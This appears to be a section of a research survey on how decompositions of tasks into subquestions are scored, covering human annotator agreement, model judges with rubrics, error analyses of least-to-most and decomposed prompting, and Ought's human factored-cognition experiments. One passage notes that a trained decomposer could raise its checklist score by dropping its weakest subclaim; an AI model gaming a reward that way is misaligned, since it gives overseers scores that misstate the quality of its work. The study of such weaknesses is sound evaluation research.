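A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Fleiss' kappa, the version in the table, handles more than two annotators. On completeness, pairs of annotators agreed about 87% of the time. If 85% of all their answers were "complete", two people answering at random in those proportions would agree 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). The observed 87% is about halfway between 74.5% and 100%, so kappa is about 0.5. Clarity had almost the same raw agreement but a higher kappa, which means the annotators' answers on clarity were more evenly divided between yes and no.

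Annotators agreed least on completeness and coherence, the two criteria that matter most to a decomposition score. Completeness is the same idea as coverage. Coherence is close to validity, since a piece is coherent if it still belongs to the original. In the annotation guidelines' example, a bad decomposition splits "James was born in 1998" into "James was born" and "1998 exists". Real cases are less clear, and at least one annotator dissented on coherence for more than a quarter of the items.

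Agreement on uniqueness may have been high partly because the methods differed so much. FActScore, a method from 2023, scored close to zero on uniqueness because it produces long lists of overlapping subclaims, some as trivial as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date". Such duplicates are easy to spot. These lists may also have weakened the blinding, since an annotator who had read about FActScore could probably recognise its output.

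*FINEVERIFY* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) helps search agents choose among several candidate answers. It splits the question into subquestions, each stating one requirement that the right answer must meet, and checks every candidate against all of them. Zhao and colleagues checked the decompositions more simply, by reading 30 from each of two models and judging whether the subquestions preserved the original question's requirements. All 30 from GPT-5-mini did, and so did 29 of the 30 from Gemini 3 Flash, with a minor error in the other.

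These samples are small. If 5% of a model's decompositions were faulty, a sample of 30 would still contain no faulty ones about one time in five. The check also produced only one verdict per decomposition, so it doesn't show whether a second reader would have agreed, and the kappa of 0.5 on completeness gives some reason to doubt it. A single lost requirement can matter a lot in this system. In a sample of wrong answers from Gemini 3 Flash, the model marked 67 of 83 requirements as met, so only a few subquestions separated these answers from right ones.

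The subquestions also exposed mistakes in the benchmark. One question asked about an article whose author had won an architecture medal. Checking the subquestion about the medal turned up no support even for the official answer, because the author and the medallist were two people with the same name. Zhao and colleagues confirmed 10 errors of this or a similar kind among 200 questions. Those errors were in questions and answers, but people also write reference plans, which offer more room for mistakes than short answers do.

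### Model judges with rubrics

Human marking is slow, so most recent work uses a language model with written instructions instead. Gao and colleagues' benchmark, SwarmBench, has 400 samples from eight tasks, including mathematics, downloading batches of files, finding the cause of software failures and writing long surveys. They tested ten models as the orchestrator, from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 down to the small Qwen3-30B. All ten drew their executors from the same pool of six cheaper models. The orchestrator could not use tools or answer the task itself, so it could not make up for a bad plan by doing the work alone.

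The judge reads the record of a run and scores decomposition, delegation and aggregation from 0 to 100 each. In the rubric, 90 and above means excellent, and 40 to 69 means partly adequate with notable weaknesses. To score high on decomposition, the orchestrator must split the task into a few meaningful subproblems that fit the task's structure, and show awareness of their dependencies. The rubric lists typical failures, such as jumping straight to an answer, writing a vague plan like "analyze everything", inventing subproblems that don't belong to the task, and repeating one subproblem under several labels.

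The judge scores suitability for the executor mostly under delegation, considering whether the orchestrator chose a helper model that suits the subtask and whether one helper could finish it. This partly separates the quality of the split from its fit with the team, but an oversized subtask can lose marks twice, under decomposition for being too coarse and under delegation for being too broad.

Under the rubric, the judge is supposed to score the orchestrator's actions, "not the final task correctness". But the judge still has access to the run, so a correct answer may influence the scores. Hiding the answer would be a stronger safeguard than an instruction to ignore it. The judge also has to infer the decomposition from the run, partly from the orchestrator's first thinking step, because the rubric treats decomposition as implicit reasoning rather than an explicit action.

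To test the judge, Gao and colleagues had a human annotator score 50 runs from each of the eight tasks on the same three dimensions. They report Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's, which compares only their rank order.

| Dimension | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | 0.793 | 0.701 |
| Delegation | 0.770 | 0.684 |
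| Aggregation | 0.726 | 0.739 |

A Pearson correlation of 0.793 means that a straight-line prediction from the judge's marks would account for about 63% of the variation in the human's marks (0.793²). Gao and colleagues describe the agreement as relatively strong, which is fair for comparing averages over many runs, but it is too weak to show whether one plan is slightly better than another. A correlation also can't reveal a constant bias, because a judge that gave every run 20 points more than the human would still correlate perfectly.

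There was only one human annotator, so we don't know how closely two people's scores would agree. The judge is about as good as a second person if their scores would correlate at 0.8, but much worse if they would correlate at 0.95. The runs also come from eight very different tasks and from orchestrators of very different strength, which makes high correlations easier to reach. A judge that could only tell strong orchestrators from weak ones would still get some correlation without assessing the individual plans.

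A rubric can also leave something out. During training, Magomere and colleagues have a model judge score each subclaim on a five-item checklist. A subclaim scores zero unless it is one complete, checkable statement. The other items are whether it would help a search find the right evidence, has the necessary qualifiers, names things explicitly and avoids adding information. The decomposition's score is the geometric mean of its subclaims' scores. None of the items concerns coverage, so a decomposer can raise this score by dropping its weakest subclaim. Their training also rewards correct verdicts from the verifier, which discourages dropping a subclaim, at least when it is the false one.

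### Error types

Two plans can both score 60 for quite different reasons. An error taxonomy keeps the reasons apart. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, use six types of error on 4,209 planning problems, some of which include images or video. In the main setting, a model writes a complete plan and a sequence of tool calls before anything runs. The judge then looks for each of these errors separately:

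- misunderstanding the goal;
- leaving out part of the task (or, when the model plans one step at a time, stopping too early);
- breaking an explicit constraint;
- faulty logic, such as a missing prerequisite, a circular dependency or an impossible order;
- misusing a tool;
- hallucination, such as calling a tool that does not exist or using a result that is not yet available.

A plan counts as correct only if it is free of all six, and it also receives a grade from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.2. The list covers most of the criteria for a good decomposition, but not redundancy or suitable size. The judge's instructions for single steps forbid penalising a valid step for inefficiency. The plans are sequences of tool calls for one agent, so the benchmark does not test how well a planner divides work among several agents.

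The separate error rates can help show which errors to fix first. GPT-5 wrote correct plans for 74.5% of the problems. It misunderstood the goal in 0.3%, left out part of the task in 2.9%, and broke a constraint in 16.4%, so someone trying to improve it should start with constraints. InternVL3.5-30B, the weakest of the 12 models, wrote correct plans for 8.4%, and almost half of its plans were incomplete.

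Sun and colleagues give the judge a reference plan but treat it as one workable solution among several. Departing from it is not in itself a logic error if the alternative is feasible and meets the constraints. They tested whether the judge, Gemini 3 Pro, follows this rule on plans that people had marked as correct. It accepted 209 of the 213 plans that followed the reference and 50 of the 54 that took a different route. The rejection rate was higher for the different routes (7.4% against 1.9%), but there were only four rejected plans in each group, and GPT-5 did not show this pattern as judge. Both judges rate sound alternatives far more favorably than edge F1, which can give them a score of zero.

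The reference is still essential. Sun and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts, made with and without the reference, with human labels for 720 plans, 60 from each model. The counts in this table follow from the agreement, precision and recall they report.

| | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human label | 92.2% | 80.8% |
| Kappa | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Good plans rejected (of 413) | 12 | 42 |
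| Faulty plans accepted (of 307) | 44 | 96 |

Without a reference, the judge accepted nearly a third of the plans that people had marked as faulty. Systems in everyday use have no reference either, because they plan for questions that nobody has planned before. Judging their plans is likely to give results closer to those in the right-hand column, although models newer than Gemini 3 Pro may do better.

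With the reference, the judge's mistakes were mostly lenient, but they varied by planner. It accepted 40.0% of the plans from InternVL3.5-30B, while people accepted 31.7%. For GPT-5, it was slightly stricter than people were (85.0% against 86.7%). The gap between a strong and a weak planner therefore looks smaller in the judge's scores than in human ones. Sun and colleagues found no clear sign that Gemini 3 Pro favours its own plans. It accepted them 3.3 percentage points more often than people did, a smaller excess than for several other models' plans. The choice of judge made a large difference to agreement with human labels. Given the same plans and references, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with 78.6% of the labels and Qwen3-VL-235B with 75.1%.

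Agreement on the individual error types was 89.7%, but Sun and colleagues do not correct this figure for chance. Most plans do not contain most of the errors, so a marker who never reported any would, by the judge's own labels, be right about 95% of the time on GPT-5's plans and 68% of the time on InternVL3.5-30B's. The agreement figure therefore shows little about whether the judge can tell a logic error from a broken constraint.

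### Do higher marks predict success?

There is less evidence on whether scores predict performance than on agreement, and much of it compares averages for groups of plans. Gabriel and colleagues found that, among reference-plan scores, the structural similarity index best predicted performance on sequential tasks and tool F1 mattered most on parallel ones. This makes sense because a sequence fails if its order is wrong, while parallel subtasks mainly need the right tools. But the test favoured systems that followed the reference graphs, because the expected answers came from running functions written to fit those graphs. A system that solved a task differently had a harder time reproducing those answers.

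In the fact-checking study, human marks and success can be compared only method by method. Magomere and colleagues measured success with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. Their trained decomposer reached 71.8%, ahead of a prompted Llama-3.1-405B at 71.1%, VeriScore at 69.8% and FActScore at 65.5%. The trained decomposer also received better human marks than the much larger Llama model on most criteria, and FActScore had the worst marks for uniqueness. The methods rank in roughly the same order on both measures, but four methods are too few to separate the effect of decomposition quality from that of other differences between them. Magomere and colleagues do not report a closer test, which would check whether, of two decompositions of the same sentence, the one with better marks more often led to the right verdict.

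Their training experiments come closer to testing cause and effect. They rewarded one version of the decomposer for correct format and for the verifier's success, and rewarded another for its score on the quality checklist as well. Adding the checklist raised macro-F1 from 71.7% to 73.2% on one dataset and from 66.1% to 67.2% on another. So the quality scores added some information about success beyond the verifier's verdicts. The gains are small, though, and on the second dataset the untrained model scored 68.6%, higher than either trained version.

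Of the 60 FineVerify decompositions checked, 59 passed, so there is too little variation to test whether passing the check predicts success. There is evidence that splitting the question into subquestions helps. When at least one candidate was correct, Zhao and colleagues used subquestions to pick a correct one 90.7% of the time with GPT-5-mini and 94.1% with Gemini 3 Flash. When the same models gave each candidate one overall score instead, the rates were 87.1% and 92.0%. This comparison doesn't show whether better subquestions would help more.

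SwarmBench reports process scores and accuracy for ten orchestrators, and GPT-5.4 ranked first on both. However, the orchestrator also combines the results, and GPT-5.4 scored well on aggregation too, so its accuracy may be due as much to aggregation as to its plans. Across tasks, higher decomposition scores did not consistently go with higher accuracy. Mathematics had the lowest decomposition scores of all eight tasks, but orchestrators solved between 44% and 83% of its problems. Decomposition scores were higher for finding the causes of software failures, but no orchestrator's accuracy exceeded 10%. Some tasks are harder for the executors than others, so comparing decomposition scores between tasks does not predict which task will have higher accuracy. Gao and colleagues do not report whether runs with higher decomposition scores succeeded more often within the same task.

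The best evidence comes from an experiment by Sun and colleagues on 200 tasks from each of two test environments for agents, ToolSandbox and τ²-bench. A model wrote a plan and carried it out. Gemini 3 Pro then criticised the plan, giving its grade, its error types and a diagnosis. The model revised the plan once and carried out the new version. The critic could see hidden information about the correct solution but was told not to reveal any of it. The table shows each measure before and after the revision.

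| | Correct plans (%) | Result of execution |
|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, GPT-4o | 61.5 → 84.5 | 79.2 → 83.3 |
| ToolSandbox, Qwen3-VL-235B | 75.5 → 88.0 | 79.1 → 84.6 |
| ToolSandbox, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.5 → 92.0 | 86.0 → 89.4 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4o | 35.0 → 65.5 | 0.56 → 0.63 |
| τ²-bench, Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.5 → 62.5 | 0.58 → 0.61 |
| τ²-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.0 → 83.5 | 0.62 → 0.69 |

Execution improved in all six cases, so the marks contain information about success. But the plans improved far more than the results. On τ²-bench, the share of correct plans rose by 30 to 40 percentage points, while the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.03 to 0.07. If the whole gain came from faulty plans that became correct, each corrected plan raised the reward by only about 0.1 to 0.2 on average.

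These agents may often recover from a faulty plan during the run, or fail despite a correct one, which could explain the weak link. Some of the improvement in the plans may also be an artefact, because Gemini 3 Pro is both the critic and the benchmark's main judge, and a plan revised to meet a judge's objections will score better with that judge in particular. The ToolSandbox results also call for caution because they measure how closely a run resembles an expected one, which partly repeats the problem with reference plans.

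Before revision, better plan scores did not always come with better execution. On ToolSandbox, 75.5% of Qwen3-VL-235B's initial plans were correct, compared with 61.5% of GPT-4o's, but the two models did equally well when they carried them out. Qwen3-VL-235B did slightly better with no plan (80.7) than with its own initial plan (79.1). Each model executed its own plans, so GPT-4o may have been the better executor. Sun and colleagues report averages over all 200 tasks, so it is unclear whether execution improved on the same tasks where the plan did.

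## Where do errors arise in least-to-most prompting and its successors?

One way to score decompositions separately is to read failed runs and note which step went wrong in each. Zhou and colleagues did this in 2022 for least-to-most prompting, in which a model first lists subquestions and then answers them in order. They used models from the GPT-3 family, which are far weaker than those of late 2026, so their error rates are out of date. Researchers have since done the same for later systems. In most of these analyses, the decomposition was correct and a later step failed, but grade-school mathematics was an exception.

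### Word lists and commands

In last-letter concatenation, the model has to join the last letters of the words in a list, so "think, machine, learning" gives "keg". The planner breaks the list into growing sublists (the first two words, then the first three, and so on), and the executor adds one letter at a time. Zhou and colleagues tested code-davinci-002 on 500 random lists of each length. Final-answer accuracy fell from 94.0% on lists of four words to 74.0% on lists of 12.

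The decompositions were 100% correct at every length, although this figure comes from a different model, text-davinci-002. The difference matters little because text-davinci-002's final accuracy also fell as the lists grew longer, from 94% to 66% on a sample of 100 lists per length. All of its errors therefore arose after decomposition.

Longer lists give the executor more chances to make a mistake, since a four-word list takes three answers and a 12-word list takes 11. If code-davinci-002 got each answer right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve 94% of the four-word lists (0.98³) and 80% of the 12-word lists (0.98¹¹). It actually solved only 74% of the 12-word lists, so the steps may also have become harder as the string grew. Of 20 failures sampled from the 12-word lists, 19 included a mistake in joining the letters, usually a dropped or added letter. Only one included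 a wrong last letter for a word.

In the SCAN benchmark, a model translates commands into actions. For example, "look thrice after jump" becomes jump, look, look, look. In the benchmark's "length split", the test commands require longer action sequences than the training commands. Code-davinci-002 translated 99.7% of the test commands correctly and failed on 13, all of which it had decomposed correctly. In six of the failures, it misapplied "twice" or "thrice" to a phrase containing "around". "Run around right" means turning right and then running, repeated four times, so adding "thrice" makes 12 repetitions, but in one case the model wrote nine. In the other seven, it treated "after" as "and", which put the two halves of the command in the wrong order. The miscounts are executor errors and the ordering mistakes are composer errors, though the same model performed both roles.

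The older code-davinci-001 scored only 60.7%, and 7 of its 20 sampled failures contained a decomposition error. In one of them, the model skipped the intermediate phrase "jump around left" when decomposing "jump around left twice". It still translated the longer phrase correctly, and the run failed only because the model read "after" as "and". Counting the failed runs that contain a decomposition error can therefore overstate how many failed because of one.

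These tasks are weak tests of planning. Zhou and colleagues themselves attribute their exceptional results on both to how straightforward the decomposition is.

### Twenty failures in reading and arithmetic

DROP, a benchmark of questions about short passages, is less regular. With least-to-most prompting, code-davinci-002 correctly answered 82.45% of its numerical questions about general passages and 73.42% of those about American football passages. Zhou and colleagues read 20 randomly chosen failures and sorted them by cause.

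| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decomposition | 4 | The only subquestion rephrased the original question |
| Wrong answer to a subquestion | 13 | The passage gave 2.18%, but the model added a neighbouring figure and answered 5.82% |
| Wrong reference answer | 3 | The benchmark gave 417 for 177 + 22 + 219, and the model correctly answered 418 |

The sample supports the claim that execution errors were more common than decomposition errors. If the two were equally common, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would arise about one time in 20. But with only 20 failures, the sample cannot show how much more common execution errors were. Decomposition errors account for 20% of the sampled failures, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 42%.

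The sample also contains no successes, so it misses bad decompositions that ended in a right answer. At an accuracy of 80%, there are 80 successes for every 20 failures. If 5% of those successes had a bad decomposition, that would add four bad decompositions, as many as in the failures. A bad decomposition could easily end in a right answer when a subquestion only rephrases the original, since a model that can answer the original directly will get it right anyway.

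### What changes when a person writes the decomposition

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, code-davinci-002 solved 62.39% of problems with least-to-most prompting and 60.87% with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step without first listing subquestions. The gap was wider on problems that need at least five steps, at 45.23% against 39.07%. Zhou and colleagues report that the model could eventually solve almost all the problems it had failed when they gave it a manually written decomposition, but they give no figure for this.

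If the claim is right, the planner was the main obstacle on GSM8K. But "eventually" may mean after several attempts, and someone who knows a problem failed can keep rewriting the subquestions until the model succeeds. The person writing the subquestions also does part of the reasoning, because much of the difficulty of a word problem is deciding what to calculate. Zhou and colleagues similarly say that anyone who can break a problem into parts they can solve has essentially solved it.

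The DROP and GSM8K findings also come from different tests. The team looked for the mistake in each DROP run as it stood, but for GSM8K they changed the decomposition and checked whether the failure went away. The two tests can give different results for the same run. If an executor gets a difficult subquestion wrong, someone reading the run will record an execution error, even though easier subquestions might have prevented it.

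Examples of how to split mathematics problems also did not teach the models to break down a common-sense question such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", so each domain needed new examples. Zhou and colleagues found that generalising could be difficult even within a domain. A planner's score on arithmetic would therefore have been a poor guide to its score in other domains, at least for these models.

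### Replacing the part that fails

*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot et al., 2022) made execution errors easier to repair. Its planner writes a short program in which each line sends a subtask to a named "handler". A handler can be a prompt with its own worked examples, a trained model, or ordinary software such as a search engine. Developers can test each handler alone and replace a bad one without changing the rest of the system.

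One of Khot and colleagues' tasks is to take the letter at a given position from each word and join the results. text-davinci-002 had trouble finding the right letter, so they split that subtask again, with one handler to list the letters and their positions and another to pick the one required. Accuracy came close to 100%, even with more words than in the examples. When they wrote the same procedure into a single chain-of-thought prompt, accuracy was lower and fell as the number of words increased. Both versions followed the same steps, so the advantage came from giving each step its own prompt and examples.

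The remaining errors were all in execution. In one, the model picked "c" as the third letter of "Nancy", and in another it joined the letters without the required spaces. On CommaQA, a set of multi-step questions about invented films and awards, Khot and colleagues also trace most errors to wrong answers to subquestions, though they give examples but no counts.

These results do not completely rule out the planner as a source of error, because a finer decomposition fixed the letter-picking errors. The choice between two decompositions can also matter, even when a reader would find nothing wrong with either. When the weaker davinci-001 reversed long lists, removing one item at a time worked better than repeatedly cutting the list in half, though it took more calls to the model.

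Some failures come from extracting the final answer, not from planning or execution. Chain-of-thought systems often take the number after the words "answer is", so they miss a correct solution that ends "he will need 8 packs of gum". When Khot and colleagues had a language model extract the answer instead, accuracy rose from 78% to 95% on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems, and from 36% to 50.6% on GSM8K. More than three quarters of the original failures on MultiArith disappeared, so those failures were due to answer extraction rather than reasoning.

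### A harder splitting task

Sentences in ordinary English are harder to split than word lists. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) uses CFQ, a benchmark in which the model must translate questions, mostly about films, into database queries. The correct translation of a phrase such as "a art director" (the benchmark's wording) depends on the sentence it appears in, so an executor cannot translate the phrase without seeing the rest of the sentence.

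Drozdov and colleagues' method, dynamic least-to-most prompting, has the model parse a sentence into a grammatical tree. The model then uses the tree to choose relevant examples from a pool of 1,000 and to build a series of simpler sentences, which it translates from easiest to hardest. With code-davinci-002, the method averaged 95.0% across three test sets. Drozdov and colleagues also built the method up in stages on 100 validation questions.

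| Version | Correct | Errors in types | Errors in pairing lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree used only to choose examples | 55 | 24 | 11 |
| Hints from the tree added | 67 | 18 | 10 |
| Simpler sentences translated first | 83 | 15 | 0 |
| Fixed set of basic examples added | 99 | 0 | 0 |

Pairing errors arise when a query must link every item in one list to every item in another, for example four films to three people. Translating simpler sentences first eliminated these errors. The basic examples eliminated the remaining type errors, where a type is a category in the database, such as "film" or "actor".

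All four versions start from the model's parse tree of the sentence. If the trees were the same each time, bad trees made hardly any of the first version's 45 failures unavoidable, since the last version failed only once. But Drozdov and colleagues used this sample while developing the method, so 99% probably overstates its accuracy. On the test set from the same split, the full method scored 94.3%. The researchers had no correct trees for comparison, so they inspected some by hand but did not score them. The main evidence that the trees were good is therefore that the final answers were right.

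Formatting also caused errors on COGS, another translation benchmark. When the team's software added closing brackets that the model had left out, accuracy rose from 97.8% to 99.2%, so missing brackets caused nearly two thirds of the failures.

### Splitting, solving and merging

In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of each stage separately. In their method, Llama 3 70B judges whether a problem is simple enough to solve. If not, it splits the problem and does the same with each part. It solves the smallest parts, then merges the answers until it has an answer to the original problem. The task was again to take the letter at a given position from each word in a list, with 100 lists of each length. The prompts contained examples of this task in one setting and only examples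 of different tasks in the other.

The figures for splitting, solving and merging are the percentages of individual steps that were correct. The last column is the percentage of whole lists with a correct final answer.

| Examples in prompt | Words | Splitting | Solving | Merging | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task | 5 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 98 |
| Same task | 10 | 100 | 97 | 98 | 91 |
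| Same task | 20 | 100 | 98 | 97 | 85 |
| Same task | 50 | 100 | 98 | 97 | 80 |
| Same task | 70 | 100 | 98 | 96 | 84 |
| Same task | 90 | 94 | 87 | 94 | 45 |
| Other tasks | 5 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 93 |
| Other tasks | 10 | 100 | 93 | 99 | 85 |
| Other tasks | 20 | 100 | 92 | 96 | 71 |
| Other tasks | 50 | 100 | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| Other tasks | 70 | 100 | 93 | 85 | 28 |
| Other tasks | 90 | 100 | 90 | 81 | 11 |

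When prompted with examples of other tasks, Llama 3 70B split every list correctly, but its final accuracy fell to 11%. Most individual steps were still right, but a long list needs so many steps that at least one usually fails. Examples of the same task mostly improved solving and merging, which raised final accuracy on 50-word lists from 42% to 80%. The two settings also used different solving prompts and task wording, so the examples may not explain the whole gain.

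A correct split can still be a poor one for the executor. When given examples of the same task, the system made about 20 model calls per 50-word list but about 10 per 90-word list. It must have cut the longest lists into fewer, longer pieces, which may explain why solving accuracy fell from 98% to 87%. The splitting score barely reflects this problem, since 94% of the splits still counted as correct.

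### When stage accuracies multiply

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues give a formula for the accuracy *A* of a problem that the model splits into *w* parts:

*A* = *d* × *m* × *A*₁ × *A*₂ × … × *A*ᵥᵥ, where the last factor belongs to part *w*.

Here *d* is the chance of a correct split and *m* is the chance of a correct merge. Each remaining factor is the accuracy on one part. If the model splits that part again, the same formula gives its accuracy.

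The formula works well for the 10-word lists with examples of other tasks. The system made four calls per list, which fits one split, two solutions and one merge. The predicted accuracy is 1.00 × 0.93² × 0.99, or 86%, and the actual accuracy was 85%. For longer lists, suppose the model halves the list three times, giving eight pieces and seven merges. The predicted accuracy is then 10% for 90 words, close to the actual 11%, but 18% for 70 words, well below the actual 28%. The model may have split the lists differently, but the formula can also fail because it assumes that errors are independent and that no later step repairs them.

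These assumptions affect the system's success rate even when the accuracy of each stage stays the same. In an invented example of 100 runs, the planner fails in 10, the executor in 20 and the composer in 10. The system succeeds in about 65 runs if the errors are independent (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9), in 80 if they all fall on the same 20 hard questions, and in 60 if no run has more than one error.

If the errors are independent but the composer still finds the right answer in a quarter of the runs where an earlier stage failed, the system does better than the product of the stage accuracies. An earlier stage fails in 28% of runs, so these repairs raise the success rate by 7 percentage points, to about 72%. Evaluators can account for dependence between errors by measuring each stage only on runs where all earlier stages succeeded. Those accuracies can be multiplied safely, but the product still leaves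 out repaired runs.

In the Llama experiments, the merging prompt invited the model to fix mistakes in the sub-answers. In a related task, a faulty split could produce an instruction to reverse a list without including the list. The merging step sometimes compensated for this gap by solving the whole problem directly, which hid the planner's mistake. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues point out that merging then becomes another attempt at the original problem and no longer depends on the accuracy of the sub-answers.

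### Newer models

Models newer than Llama 3 70B, which dates from 2024, still make mistakes both in planning and afterwards. GPT-5 wrote some faulty plans in the benchmark by Sun and colleagues. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5-mini chose some wrong candidates even though the decompositions the researchers checked were sound. These results don't include a breakdown of failed runs into planning, execution and merging errors, so they can't show whether the 13-to-4 pattern from DROP still holds.

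## What did experiments with people show about judging subquestions?

Language models were too weak for open-ended reasoning in 2018, so Ought tested factored cognition with people. Participants wrote subquestions, answered them and judged the answers, and each saw only a small part of the task. These experiments and later human studies suggest that people can find errors more easily in small pieces than in a whole. But people often failed to notice when the pieces together did not support the conclusion, and they were no better than chance at guessing which of two decompositions would help more.

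### Mosaic and Relay

Ought built a web app called Mosaic for answering questions recursively. A participant opened a "workspace" containing one question and either answered it or wrote subquestions, which other participants received in separate workspaces. In late 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour sessions, each with 7 to 10 people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In six sessions, participants worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, usually with 90 seconds per workspace.

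The groups solved only a few of the questions they tried. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least one to two hours, and the sessions ended after an hour. Ought thought the groups could have solved many or all of the questions with more time. The 90-second limit also made people frantic. Ought came to prefer limiting how much text could go into or out of a workspace, for example to 400 characters.

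To save time for the informative parts, Ought added "oracles", users with unlimited time and full background information. An oracle directly answered any subquestion that further splitting would clearly answer, and ordinary participants worked on the rest. When a tree of questions fails despite this help, the cause is more likely to be a bad decomposition and less likely to be an executor's slip. However, an oracle who has read the whole passage can hide a planner's mistake by guessing what a badly worded subquestion was supposed to ask, which a worker with only the subquestion couldn't do.

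In Relay, also from 2018, people took turns on the same problem. Each player spent ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then left notes for the next player. Ought did not require subquestions, because it wanted to see what strategies people would invent. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles that checks answers automatically. By Ought's first count, 98 users made 281 attempts on 40 problems and solved four of them. A later count was 103 players.

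The result of four out of 40 may partly reflect how little time most problems got. The attempts add up to about 47 hours, or an average of 70 minutes per problem, and 15 problems had fewer than five attempts. Someone working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so they might also have run out of time on some of them. Ought did not run a controlled comparison with people working alone.

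Some of the failures had little to do with how players divided the work. In the longest chain, 41 players with ten minutes each spent nearly seven hours in total on a problem about numbers that contain every digit. The program had to keep track of which digits a number contained, but one faulty line left out the first digit, and none of the players found the bug. On another problem, 13 attempts produced an answer that was off by only about one part in a hundred million, which the website counted as wrong. An outcome score gives both groups zero, however good their plans were.

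The players also differed widely in skill, and some could not have solved the problems even when working alone. Ought wrote that this "makes it more difficult to say whether failures are due to decomposition."

Relay provided some informal evidence about what makes a subtask useful. One player recalled making the most progress when the notes gave a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. A newcomer could do that in ten minutes without understanding the whole problem. On other problems, the player had ten pages of notes to read, which sometimes took the whole turn. The prime-number test met two of the criteria for a good decomposition because it was self-contained and a suitable size for a ten-minute worker.

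### Splitting the evaluation instead of the task

In March 2019 Ought stopped asking people to solve problems in pieces and began asking them to evaluate other people's answers in pieces. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Where experts or AI systems can already produce good answers, people don't need to rebuild them from tiny steps. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku. Solving any interesting problem in pieces had also required enormous trees of subtasks. Finally, evaluations are more useful than demonstrations for training AI systems. A system can learn to imitate a demonstration of good work, but from evaluations it can also learn which of two imperfect attempts is better.

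The new experiments used a game. A judge had to decide what the writer of a music review thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters and so never saw the whole review. Two experts who had read it offered different answers. One was honest and the other tried to make a wrong answer look plausible, but neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question started a new round, in which a different judge had to choose between the experts' two answers to it. This continued until a judge chose without asking another question.

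The judge is a planner in this game, because they have to find subquestions that will expose the liar. Ought expected good strategies to emerge as people played, but they mostly did not. Many of the players' strategies suited only these rules and these reviews, and Ought's own staff also found it hard to write better ones. One strategy was to split each expert's answer into separate claims and demand evidence for each. Another was to ask the experts what procedure the judge should use to decide between them. Ought considered none of the strategies sufficient alone.

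The trees were still too large. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments for a tree with 42 subquestions, and after more than two months the original question still had no answer. Ought then let the experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest. This let games finish, but each one tested only one path through the tree.

A single careless mistake could also let the dishonest expert win the game. Ought planned to reduce these mistakes by giving each subtask to several people and letting them vote. If each person is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong about 3% of the time, but voting helps much less if the same trick fools everyone.

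### Judging an argument one step at a time

For its next experiment, published in January 2020, Ought replaced the game with written arguments. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or equally sure that it was false. The expert then built a "claim tree" to support the claim, with several subclaims each backed by short quotes from the review. A different expert added quotes that undermined the argument.

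The judges had not read the review, and each saw only one step of the tree. Some saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. This estimate is close to a decomposition score because it depends on whether the subclaims support the main claim, not on whether they are true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true, which is more like checking an executor's work. A tree failed if its weakest step failed.

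Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. The full trees had 207 steps, about four each, and at least four people judged every step. Ought collected 2,722 judgments, including those from tests of shorter versions. People who saw only the claim were guessing. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose between true and false, they judged 20 of 51 claims correctly.

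Ought combined several estimates into one verdict by choosing a percentile and a threshold. A step passes if the estimate at that percentile is above the threshold. The 25th percentile is the estimate a quarter of the way up from the lowest, and the 1st percentile is close to the lowest. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that were accepted. The counts in the last three rows are calculated from the rates Ought reports.

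| Percentile and threshold | True claims accepted (of 24) | False claims accepted (of 25) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, 23% | 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| 1st, 29% | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| 25th, 50% | 12 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 50th, 75% | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

The good results in the first row come from settings that Ought picked after seeing the data, by searching for the highest recall that kept precision above 80%. The third row uses settings that someone could plausibly have chosen in advance, and there the judges accepted half of the true claims and about a third of the false ones. If the judgments were unrelated to the truth, a gap at least that large in the right direction would still arise about one time in six.

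The settings matter so much because judges disagreed widely about the same step. Judges also tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, even for claims that the experts considered false. Still, the judgments partly distinguished false trees from true ones. At the 25th percentile, nine of the false trees had a step rated below 25%, compared with one of the true trees.

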